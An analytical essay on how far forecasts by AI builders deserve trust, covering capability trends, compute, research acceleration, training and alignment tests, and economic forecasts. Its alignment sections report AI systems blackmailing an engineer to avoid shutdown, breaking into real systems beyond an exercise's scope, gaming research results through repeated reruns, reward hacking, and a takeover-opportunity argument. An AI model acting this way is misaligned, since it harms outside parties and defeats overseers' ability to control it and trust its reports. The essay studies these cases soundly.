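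According to METR (2026), time horizons doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models now reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. In a year, the slower trend would multiply that horizon by 3.3, to about 89 hours, or two working weeks. The faster trend would multiply it by ten, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

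The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such errors are quite possible, because in January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

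Equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard for AI to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extends the trend to tasks that take weeks or months assumes that the later increases will not be harder still.

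A more serious concern is that the tasks may not resemble real work. METR's November update also included tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

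Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own employees' use of AI. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of the gap could come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection Naam lists. But that probably doesn't explain all of a 33-fold gap, and the gap suggests that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for three days. Builders supplied the data in this case, and an outsider worked out what it implied for other people's forecasts.

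### Chips, power, data and money

A builder can say how much compute her next model needs. Whether her company gets that compute depends on chip factories, utilities, investors and governments, and she learns little about them from training models.

Epoch AI's latest figures show that the supply of AI chips is still growing fast but may be slowing. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the combined power of chips newly sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Because total capacity is the sum of past sales, its growth will also fall toward 2.5-fold a year if sales keep growing at that rate.

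Companies also need chips to serve their customers. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A company that runs short of chips has to choose between serving paying users and training its next model. Its staff know which it chose, but outsiders mostly have to guess. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute, which would make outsiders less reliant on what staff say.

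Older growth rates look hard to sustain. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that the compute used to train notable models doubled every five months, their data every eight months and their electricity every year. Doubling every five months is a 5.3-fold increase each year, while the world's total AI chip capacity grows 3.3-fold. Training runs growing at that pace would use an ever larger share of all AI chips, and that share can't keep rising indefinitely.

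Electricity may run short sooner. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports late-2025 forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The median expert expected the world's largest data centers to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, which is growth of about 17% a year. Superforecasters expected 86 gigawatts and the general public 83. The International Energy Agency had projected between 62 and 108.

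Compared with electricity needs that double every year, 17% is very little. A single training run uses only a small part of the total, so the two can diverge, but not for long. All three groups gave similar answers, so there is no sign here that knowing about AI helps anyone forecast the construction of power lines and data centers. Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, reports Goldman's warning that the American grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck, partly because permits take so long. Utility planners and local officials would be better to ask about that than anyone who trains models.

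Funding for scaling depends on whether investors expect to earn their money back. In their written explanations, some panelists attributed high valuations and data center construction to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in large revenues. Builders can partly forecast revenue because they see early whether a new model is good enough to sell. But revenue also depends on competitors, interest rates and how much capable AI adds to economic growth.

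Builders know the most about data. If human-written text runs short, companies can train models on text that other models produce or on tasks with checkable answers. Builders try these substitutes all the time and see how well each one works.

Governments and companies could also decide to stop scaling. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes a September 12 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. A binding agreement to slow down would end the trend even if every scaling law still held. The likelihood of such an agreement is a political question, although Amodei's staff may understand his intentions better than outsiders do.

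### Whether AI speeds up its own development

AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and analyze the results. If this makes research faster, the next models arrive sooner and may speed up research further. How far this speedup will go is a mixed question, because forecasting it requires knowing both what the models do inside companies and how research effort turns into progress.

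Builders supply the first kind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who contribute code faster and run more experiments than before. OpenAI says it has met its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It adds that people still set the priorities, and that overall progress will probably not rise as fast as these measures because research has other bottlenecks.

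The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose staff examined internal data at Anthropic for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic's capabilities had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, note that METR would not be surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration.

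Most readers have to take this estimate partly on trust, deferring to METR's judgment of data that nobody outside can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR had access without being on the company's payroll, which makes it a better source than the company alone, and it did not simply repeat the company's view. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

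Interpreting the doubling requires knowledge of the other kind. Cotra starts from the formula for effective compute. Better algorithms are only one of its two factors, so doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labor and compute to test their ideas. If the two matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, and a two- to threefold speedup takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra then allows for new ideas getting harder to find and arrives at roughly ten times as much labor. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about twelve times.

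The square root is an assumption from economics, and no builder observes it. A different exponent can produce a quite different forecast from the same report from inside the company. Suppose the staff are right about the twelvefold speedup and the compute for experiments stays fixed. With an exponent of 0.5, algorithms would improve about 3.5 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.3, meaning that research depends more on compute and less on labor, they would improve about 2.1 times as fast.

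Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that compute probably did not stay fixed, because a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress would take 3.5 times as much labor if compute stayed fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubled. In the second case, compute accounts for nearly half of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below half. If that is right, a shortage of chips or a legal limit on research compute would slow the process considerably.

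Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, but weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until AI far surpasses people. Davidson thinks a doubling driven mostly by extra labor rules out economists' strongest claims that compute would hold research back, but a shortage of compute for experiments could still matter later.

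Experiments on what AI can do alone give more modest results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. They gave each model 3,000 hours of computing time on a graphics chip, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

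GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after a correction for the slowdown it caused in training, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model that happened to score well). Two newer models still did not fully match the paper, even though their training data probably included it. This suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them.

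Owen and Bye tested only one discovery, on models that their makers had replaced by the time the results came out. Their result is also compatible with METR's, because a model that cannot invent a good training method can still save a researcher most of the time she spent writing code and fixing experiments. But the speedup may reach a limit if people still have to choose the ideas and check the results, and misleading write-ups add to the checking. Builders will probably be the first to notice when that limit goes away. How much faster progress would then become depends on the exponents and the supply of chips, about which builders have less evidence.

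### Builders' forecasts against outcomes

Forecasts made a few years ago let us test whether people who know AI well predict it better than others. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts. By 2025 researchers could score 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later happened.

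| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts did so by less on all four questions. Multiplying the four ratios favors the experts' view of AI progress over the other group's by a factor of about 65, but this overstates the evidence because the questions are not independent. Language models improved faster than expected, which raised all four results together. The table therefore gives only moderate support to the idea that experts know more about where AI is going.

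The tournament gives even less support to deferring to builders in particular. Its "domain experts" specialized in subjects that included climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, and the AI experts were not necessarily builders.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat extending the trend. These results weaken the case for relying on builders' intuitions about the near future, because a layperson can extend a trend too. To do better, builders would have to know early that a trend is about to change.

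The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows how quickly events have overtaken experts' forecasts. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for 2030. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had collectively solved three, so the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest.

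*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the panel's forecasts of time horizons from April and May 2026. The 80% time horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Experts gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters gave even odds that it would do so by 2028. If the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since May, it passed eight hours in October 2026.

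On this question the superforecasters came closer than the experts, the reverse of the tournament result. They also expected artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, slightly sooner, with a median of 2047 against the experts' 2050. So the experts' 2022 lead in forecasting AI progress may not have lasted.

Extending the historical trend has again produced a good forecast. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, extended the trend, added a little for a possible acceleration, and guessed that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March METR had measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative. In November METR published a figure of 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks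 by then, so the comparison is rough, but the January forecast has held up better than Cotra expected in March.

Knowledge from inside the companies seems to have helped most in judging the speed of AI research. Lifland and colleagues, who are professional forecasters of AI progress, had published their models' predictions less than three months before METR's report. Even the most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026, which they take METR's estimate to imply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected a large one. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5.

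Mowshowitz also explains that outsiders who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had continued at its old rate. The acceleration became clear once Anthropic's unreleased models were added to the chart. Even METR's staff, who are skilled testers of AI, were surprised until they saw the internal data, so access mattered more than skill here. METR's estimate relies on data from the company whose forecast it appears to confirm, so the comparison isn't a clean test. It is still a good reason to take a company's reports about its own research seriously, even when they sound like advertising.

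These results don't show whose estimate of catastrophe to believe. The tournament's organizers divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If an expert foresaw the results in mathematics, we have some reason to trust her about the next benchmark, but no reason from these data to trust her more about extinction. However, the accuracy scores combined questions about AI with others about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so the analysis might have missed a link specific to AI. The next tournament questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and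 superforecasters at 1%.

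## How training shapes goals: what builders can measure

Judging Carlsmith's alignment-difficulty premise requires knowing how training affects what an AI system does, which builders study every day. They can directly measure how a trained model behaves in tests, and they can partly measure its *generalization*, meaning how behavior learned in training carries over to situations unlike those in training. They can't measure what goals a far more capable model would have, because no such model exists yet.

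### Why one training record fits several goals

A language model's behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which builders usually set in three stages. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. *Fine-tuning* continues with a smaller set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant responds well. Reinforcement learning comes last. At every stage an algorithm nudges the weights in the direction that would have improved the score:

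new weights = old weights + step size × direction in which the score rises fastest

Nobody writes a goal into the model during training. The training algorithm uses only the model's outputs on the training cases, so it can't distinguish between two sets of weights that give the same outputs on all those cases.

Suppose a company trains a model to write sales reports and rewards it when graders find no errors. The model might learn to be accurate, or it might learn to write whatever graders approve of. If the graders never miss an error, both policies produce the same reports. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the model learned accuracy and not approval-seeking:

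odds after = odds before × P(reports | accuracy) / P(reports | approval-seeking)

Both policies predict the reports equally well, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. Someone who began at 2 to 1 in favor of accuracy should still be at 2 to 1 after ten million good reports. To change the odds, builders need a case where the two policies would produce different reports, such as one where the graders would prefer a flattering mistake.

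The starting odds therefore matter a great deal. They depend on which policies training tends to produce, and builders have some evidence about that. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trained models on synthetic documents discussing a Model Spec, a statement of how the developer wants the model to behave. Two models could then go through identical fine-tuning and end up with different values, depending on which spec the earlier documents had discussed, because the fine-tuning examples fitted both sets of values.

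### What tests measure

In Anthropic's best-known test of this kind, a model handling a fictional company's email comes across news that an engineer is about to shut it down and evidence that the engineer is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. Builders can measure this behavior well, and anyone with access to the models can repeat the test.

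A rate like this describes only one test, and it can be imprecise even for that test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. That is 21%, but with so few runs, a standard confidence interval for the true rate spans about 11% to 35%. More runs would narrow the range but wouldn't show how the model behaves in a different exercise.

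The test's design can also raise the rate. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises. To study them, its staff built a simulated exercise and used an automated auditor to steer the models toward misbehavior. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that the auditor probably inflated these rates and that nobody knows how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. The gap is good evidence that the newer models behave better in exercises like this one, but the rates don't predict how often customers will see harm.

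Models may also recognize a test, which makes the results harder to interpret. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's written reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. The situation was fake, so these runs can't show what the models would have done in a real situation that they believed was real.

### How far good behavior carries over

To measure generalization, builders train a model on one kind of case and test it on another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the full account of how Anthropic reduced the blackmail, reports the most informative experiment of this kind. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different data.

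| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations advising people about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

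Showing the model thousands of good decisions in nearly the same situation helped surprisingly little. Adding the reasons for those decisions helped much more. The advice conversations worked as well as the best of the other datasets with 28 times less data, even though the AI only discussed a dilemma that a person faced. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why, the rate went back up to 19%.

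Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on artificial dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

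How much a perfect test score shows depends on how the company trained the model. If it trained the model on similar cases, the score is weak evidence of how the model will behave in other situations, and the company has also lost a way of detecting the problem. A layperson who hears that a model never blackmails anyone should ask how its developers achieved that. Only the developers can answer, because outsiders rarely see the training data.

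Kutasov and colleagues think the older models failed because nearly all of their alignment training consisted of conversations, with no tasks in which the AI used tools such as email. On these unfamiliar tasks, the models seem to have fallen back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. In support of this, the researchers found that training a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Just adding descriptions of unused tools to ordinary training conversations also helped a little.

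These results are encouraging, but they don't rule out that the training also made models better at recognizing an ethical test. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work and lack systematic evidence on how the methods scale to more capable models. They experimented mostly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

Lindsey (2026), a colleague at the same company, gives a less hopeful summary in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues were describing the methods that worked best after many that didn't. But a layperson who wanted to defer to Anthropic's researchers on generalization would get a different impression from each. The individual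 experiments, which both teams could accept, are a safer guide than either team's summary.

### How far bad behavior carries over

Misbehavior can generalize too, sometimes from training on a narrow task. For example, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code may start giving hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It matters for the alignment premise because a developer could cause it by accident, with training data whose flaws seem minor.

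Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why the effect is broad but uneven, with the same model answering some questions badly and others well. They varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without the wider damage, but found no strong examples of this. They could also partly predict how badly the model would answer each test question after the harmful fine-tuning, using only its internal activity on those questions before the fine-tuning.

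A builder with access to a model's internals can partly predict where a piece of bad training will do damage, which an outsider who sees only the model's answers can't do. But how training generalizes in the same model on known questions is far easier to predict than how a future model will behave in situations nobody has listed.

Large companies face a related problem with *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. Reinforcement learning tasks often have flaws that allow this. A test might check only that a file exists, so that an empty file earns full marks. The damage is small if the model learns only that it can exploit this test, but if it learns that rules don't matter when they keep it from a reward, it may break other rules as well.

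To test this, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking. It then gave the model a simulated security exercise that couldn't be completed honestly, because the only way to get the answer was to attack an outside company's systems, which were in fact also simulated. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, with a margin of error from about 26% to 52%. None of the eight ordinary Claude models ever did.

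This is stronger evidence than a correlation across released models, because the ordinary Opus 4.8 serves as a comparison. It shows that training on flawed tasks can lead to serious misbehavior in a new setting. It doesn't measure how much reward hacking an ordinary training run contains, or how much it takes to cause this misbehavior. Anthropic suspects reward hacking is the main reason some of its released models were more willing than others to push past the boundaries of a test environment, but it has not confirmed this.

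### What Anthropic's audits missed

The four real incidents show how much builders can miss even in systems they have tested at length. All four happened in exercises that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic found three in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August. The company writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

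One reason is that Anthropic's audits had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules. Another reason is that the audits were too coarse. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic produced two versions, only one of which had practiced on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it only for giving up. The version without this practice did slightly worse in the audits, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

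The company now thinks this was a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training Mythos 5 from a midpoint with more of these tasks. It then scored the new model and the released one from 1 to 10 on *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on), where lower is better. The model with the extra tasks averaged 2.8 and the released one 4.1. The difference had looked like noise before release, but staff could see it once they knew what to look for.

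Training records did not help much either. Toward the end of training, mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 2.6% of Claude Opus 4.6's training attempts and 2.5% of Mythos 5.1's. But in the later tests, Opus 4.6 was among the worst models, which had median scores between 5 and 7, while Mythos 5.1 had a median of 1. The comparison is rough because the training tasks differed between models, but it suggests that a builder who watched all of the training would not have known how either model would behave in a harder situation.

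This should make us less willing to defer when a developer says that its audits found no serious problem. A developer's report that it did find a problem deserves more trust, because it rests on particular events and usually goes against the company's interests. The same assessment also reports that biased reasoning had been falling across Anthropic's models before anyone there was tracking it, apparently as a side effect of other improvements in training.

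### The dispute over extrapolation

The results above all concern existing models, while the alignment premise is about systems that could overpower humanity. People who accept all of these results still disagree about what they imply for such systems.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, machine learning researchers skeptical of AI doom, hold that the behavior we observe in training and testing is the best guide. They object to the argument that a trained AI will probably have bad goals because far more bad goals than good ones would fit its training record. The same reasoning, they say, would predict that neural networks never learn anything useful.

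Suppose a network answers yes or no to cases described by ten yes-or-no features. That makes 1,024 possible cases, and the network trains on 1,000 of them. There are 2^24, or about 17 million, ways to answer the other 24, and only one gets them all right. If training picked among these at random, the network would get about half of the 24 right. When the answers follow a simple pattern, real networks usually do much better. Training strongly favors some solutions over others, so counting the possible solutions is little help in predicting which one it will find.

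This is a convincing reply to the counting argument, but it doesn't establish that training favors the solutions we want. Networks are good at finding simple patterns, and "write what graders approve of" may be as simple as "be accurate".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that the decisive cases differ in kind from anything in training. They often compare training to evolution. Natural selection favored our ancestors for leaving descendants, but many people used contraception once it was available. Nobody could have predicted this by watching how people behaved before contraception existed. Critics answer that evolution only shaped genes, which influence behavior indirectly, while builders adjust a network's weights directly and can correct what they find. The analogy shows that behavior can diverge from what was selected for, but it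 is a poor guide to how likely that is in AI.

Their better argument is about opportunity. Today's models have practically no chance of taking power from people, so their good behavior is what we would see whether or not they would take power if they could. Suppose an AI values taking power successfully at 100, trying and failing at −50, and carrying on with its ordinary work at 60. If p is its chance of success, it does better by trying only when:

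100p − 50(1 − p) > 60, which means p > 73%

This AI works reliably when its chance of success is 1% and tries to take over when it is 80%, though its values are the same in both cases. Suppose a second AI so dislikes the harm a takeover would require that it values success at only 50, and so would never try. As long as the chance of success, p, stays low, builders can't tell the two apart however much ordinary work they observe, just as they couldn't tell from the sales reports whether an AI was seeking accuracy or approval.

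There are two good replies. First, the example assumes an AI that weighs every option by its consequences, but a language model might avoid harming people out of habit, without any such calculation. Second, opportunities for harm vary in size. A model that can't take over the world may still be able to steal money, copy itself or mislead an auditor, and builders can observe what it does. If AI capabilities grow gradually, each generation will have somewhat larger opportunities than the last, and builders will get evidence at every step. The argument that the decisive cases differ in kind is strongest if the first AI able to take power can do so easily and in many ways, with no intermediate stage to learn from. How likely that is depends partly on how quickly AI improves.

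The two sides therefore accept different evidence. Under Belrose and Pope's approach, test results, experiments on generalization and networks' record of handling new data well all count. The most worrying discovery would then be a model that hid a harmful goal even though nothing in its training had encouraged this. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to good behavior in tests, since a dangerous AI would also behave well in them. They would want a theory of how training produces goals, one good enough to predict failures. Nobody has such a theory, as the limitations listed by Kutasov and colleagues make clear.

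The 2026 incidents bear on the dispute because the models faced real opportunities, some for ten hours or more. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to escape oversight, and it had seen milder forms of the same misbehavior before. That favors extrapolation, at least for predicting what *kinds* of misbehavior to expect. But Anthropic failed to predict how severe the misbehavior would be after a fairly small change in conditions, and the change from today's models to ones that could overpower humanity would be much larger. A builder's estimate for those systems deserves some weight because she is well informed, but unlike her estimate for the next model, it doesn't rest on measurements.

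Some builders make this distinction themselves. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) adapts a document that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote for colleagues there. Hubinger considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Someone who deferred to only one of these judgments would become more optimistic or more pessimistic depending on which one they chose. The judgment about current models rests much more on what builders can observe than the worry about future ones does.

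### What counts as a goal

Experiments can't settle part of the dispute because people mean different things by "goal". In one sense, a system has a goal if assuming it has one lets us predict its behavior well across many situations. A thermostat has a simple goal in this sense. In a more demanding sense, a system has a goal only if something inside it represents an outcome and causes it to choose actions that lead to that outcome. Builders investigate goals in the first sense by varying the situation, and in the second by examining a model's internal activity.

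In July 2026 Anthropic said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation, as they had written in their reasoning. It had withdrawn that explanation by September, after researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the task, were much more likely than the copies doing the task to conclude that the systems were real.

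Mythos 5's statements suggest that it believed it was in a simulation, but its actions suggest that this made little difference to what it did. Studies of its internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements didn't match its internal state. Anthropic says that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. They had access to the same records, so more data of the same kind might not have settled the disagreement. A philosopher of mind may have as much to contribute to this question as a builder.

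The evidence about a model's internal states may also get worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's team is working on methods that examine internal activity directly. If these methods work, builders will be able to measure goals in the demanding sense better than they can now.

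It may not even be clear whose goals are in question. A language model can play many characters, and Claude is the one that Anthropic trains it to play. When Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in one of their dilemmas a name other than Claude, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often. They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they think themselves, and this gap persisted in Opus 4.5. We could say that the model has good goals when it plays Claude and worse ones otherwise, or that only the characters have goals.

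Whether goals belong to the character a model plays or to the model itself affects what we should expect from more capable systems. If they belong to the character, a more capable model might play a well-designed character more consistently, and alignment could get easier. If the model has its own goals and plays the character to earn rewards, a more capable model might be better at keeping up the act for as long as that is useful. Both accounts fit a model that behaves well as Claude and less well under another name.

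## Economic effects of capable AI

Even if builders could say exactly how capable AI will be in 2030, economists might still disagree about what it would do to the economy. If that disagreement is small, a layperson can defer to builders on most of the economic question, because builders can answer it by forecasting their own technology. The larger the disagreement, the more the layperson needs someone else's judgment as well.

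Published forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ widely. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. They ranged from 0.07 percentage points, by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, to about 30, from Epoch AI's GATE model.

Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought forecasters mostly agree about what would follow from a given level of ability but differ over what level AI will reach. In a later draft, *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), he writes that if computers could do everything people do, "things would go bananas". AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also starts with ability, listing which jobs AI can automate as the first of three questions behind the spread in forecasts. If Cunningham is right, the economic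 effects largely follow from how capable AI becomes, and builders can supply the estimate of that ability.

### Asking about AI and the economy separately

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim with a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organizations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. They gave the probability that each of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030, then forecast economic growth and other outcomes, both overall and assuming each scenario came true.

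| Scenario for 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | Median economist's growth forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Nearly all such jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14.0% | 3.3% |

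AI counted as having an ability only if it could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Participants had to judge for themselves how quickly companies would use these abilities.

The growth forecasts are surprisingly close together. The American economy grew by about 2.4% a year in the five years to 2025. The median economist expects growth to be only about one percentage point faster than that if AI surpasses people at most tasks.

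### Splitting the variance

To find out what the economists disagreed about, Karger and colleagues pooled the forecasts and split the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into four parts. An invented example with two forecasters, Ana and Ben, shows how the split works.

Ana gives rapid progress a 75% chance, and Ben gives it 25%. Both expect 2% growth if progress is not rapid. If it is rapid, Ana expects 7% growth and Ben 3%. Each person's uncertainty about growth has a standard deviation of two percentage points in either scenario.

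1. *Own uncertainty within a scenario.* A standard deviation of 2 is a variance of 4.
2. *Disagreement about effects within a scenario.* Ana gives rapid progress three times Ben's probability, so her forecast counts three times as much there. The average is 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 = 6%, and the variance around it is 0.75 × 1² + 0.25 × 3² = 3. They agree about the other scenario, so the variance there is 0. Each scenario has an average probability of 50%, which gives 1.5.
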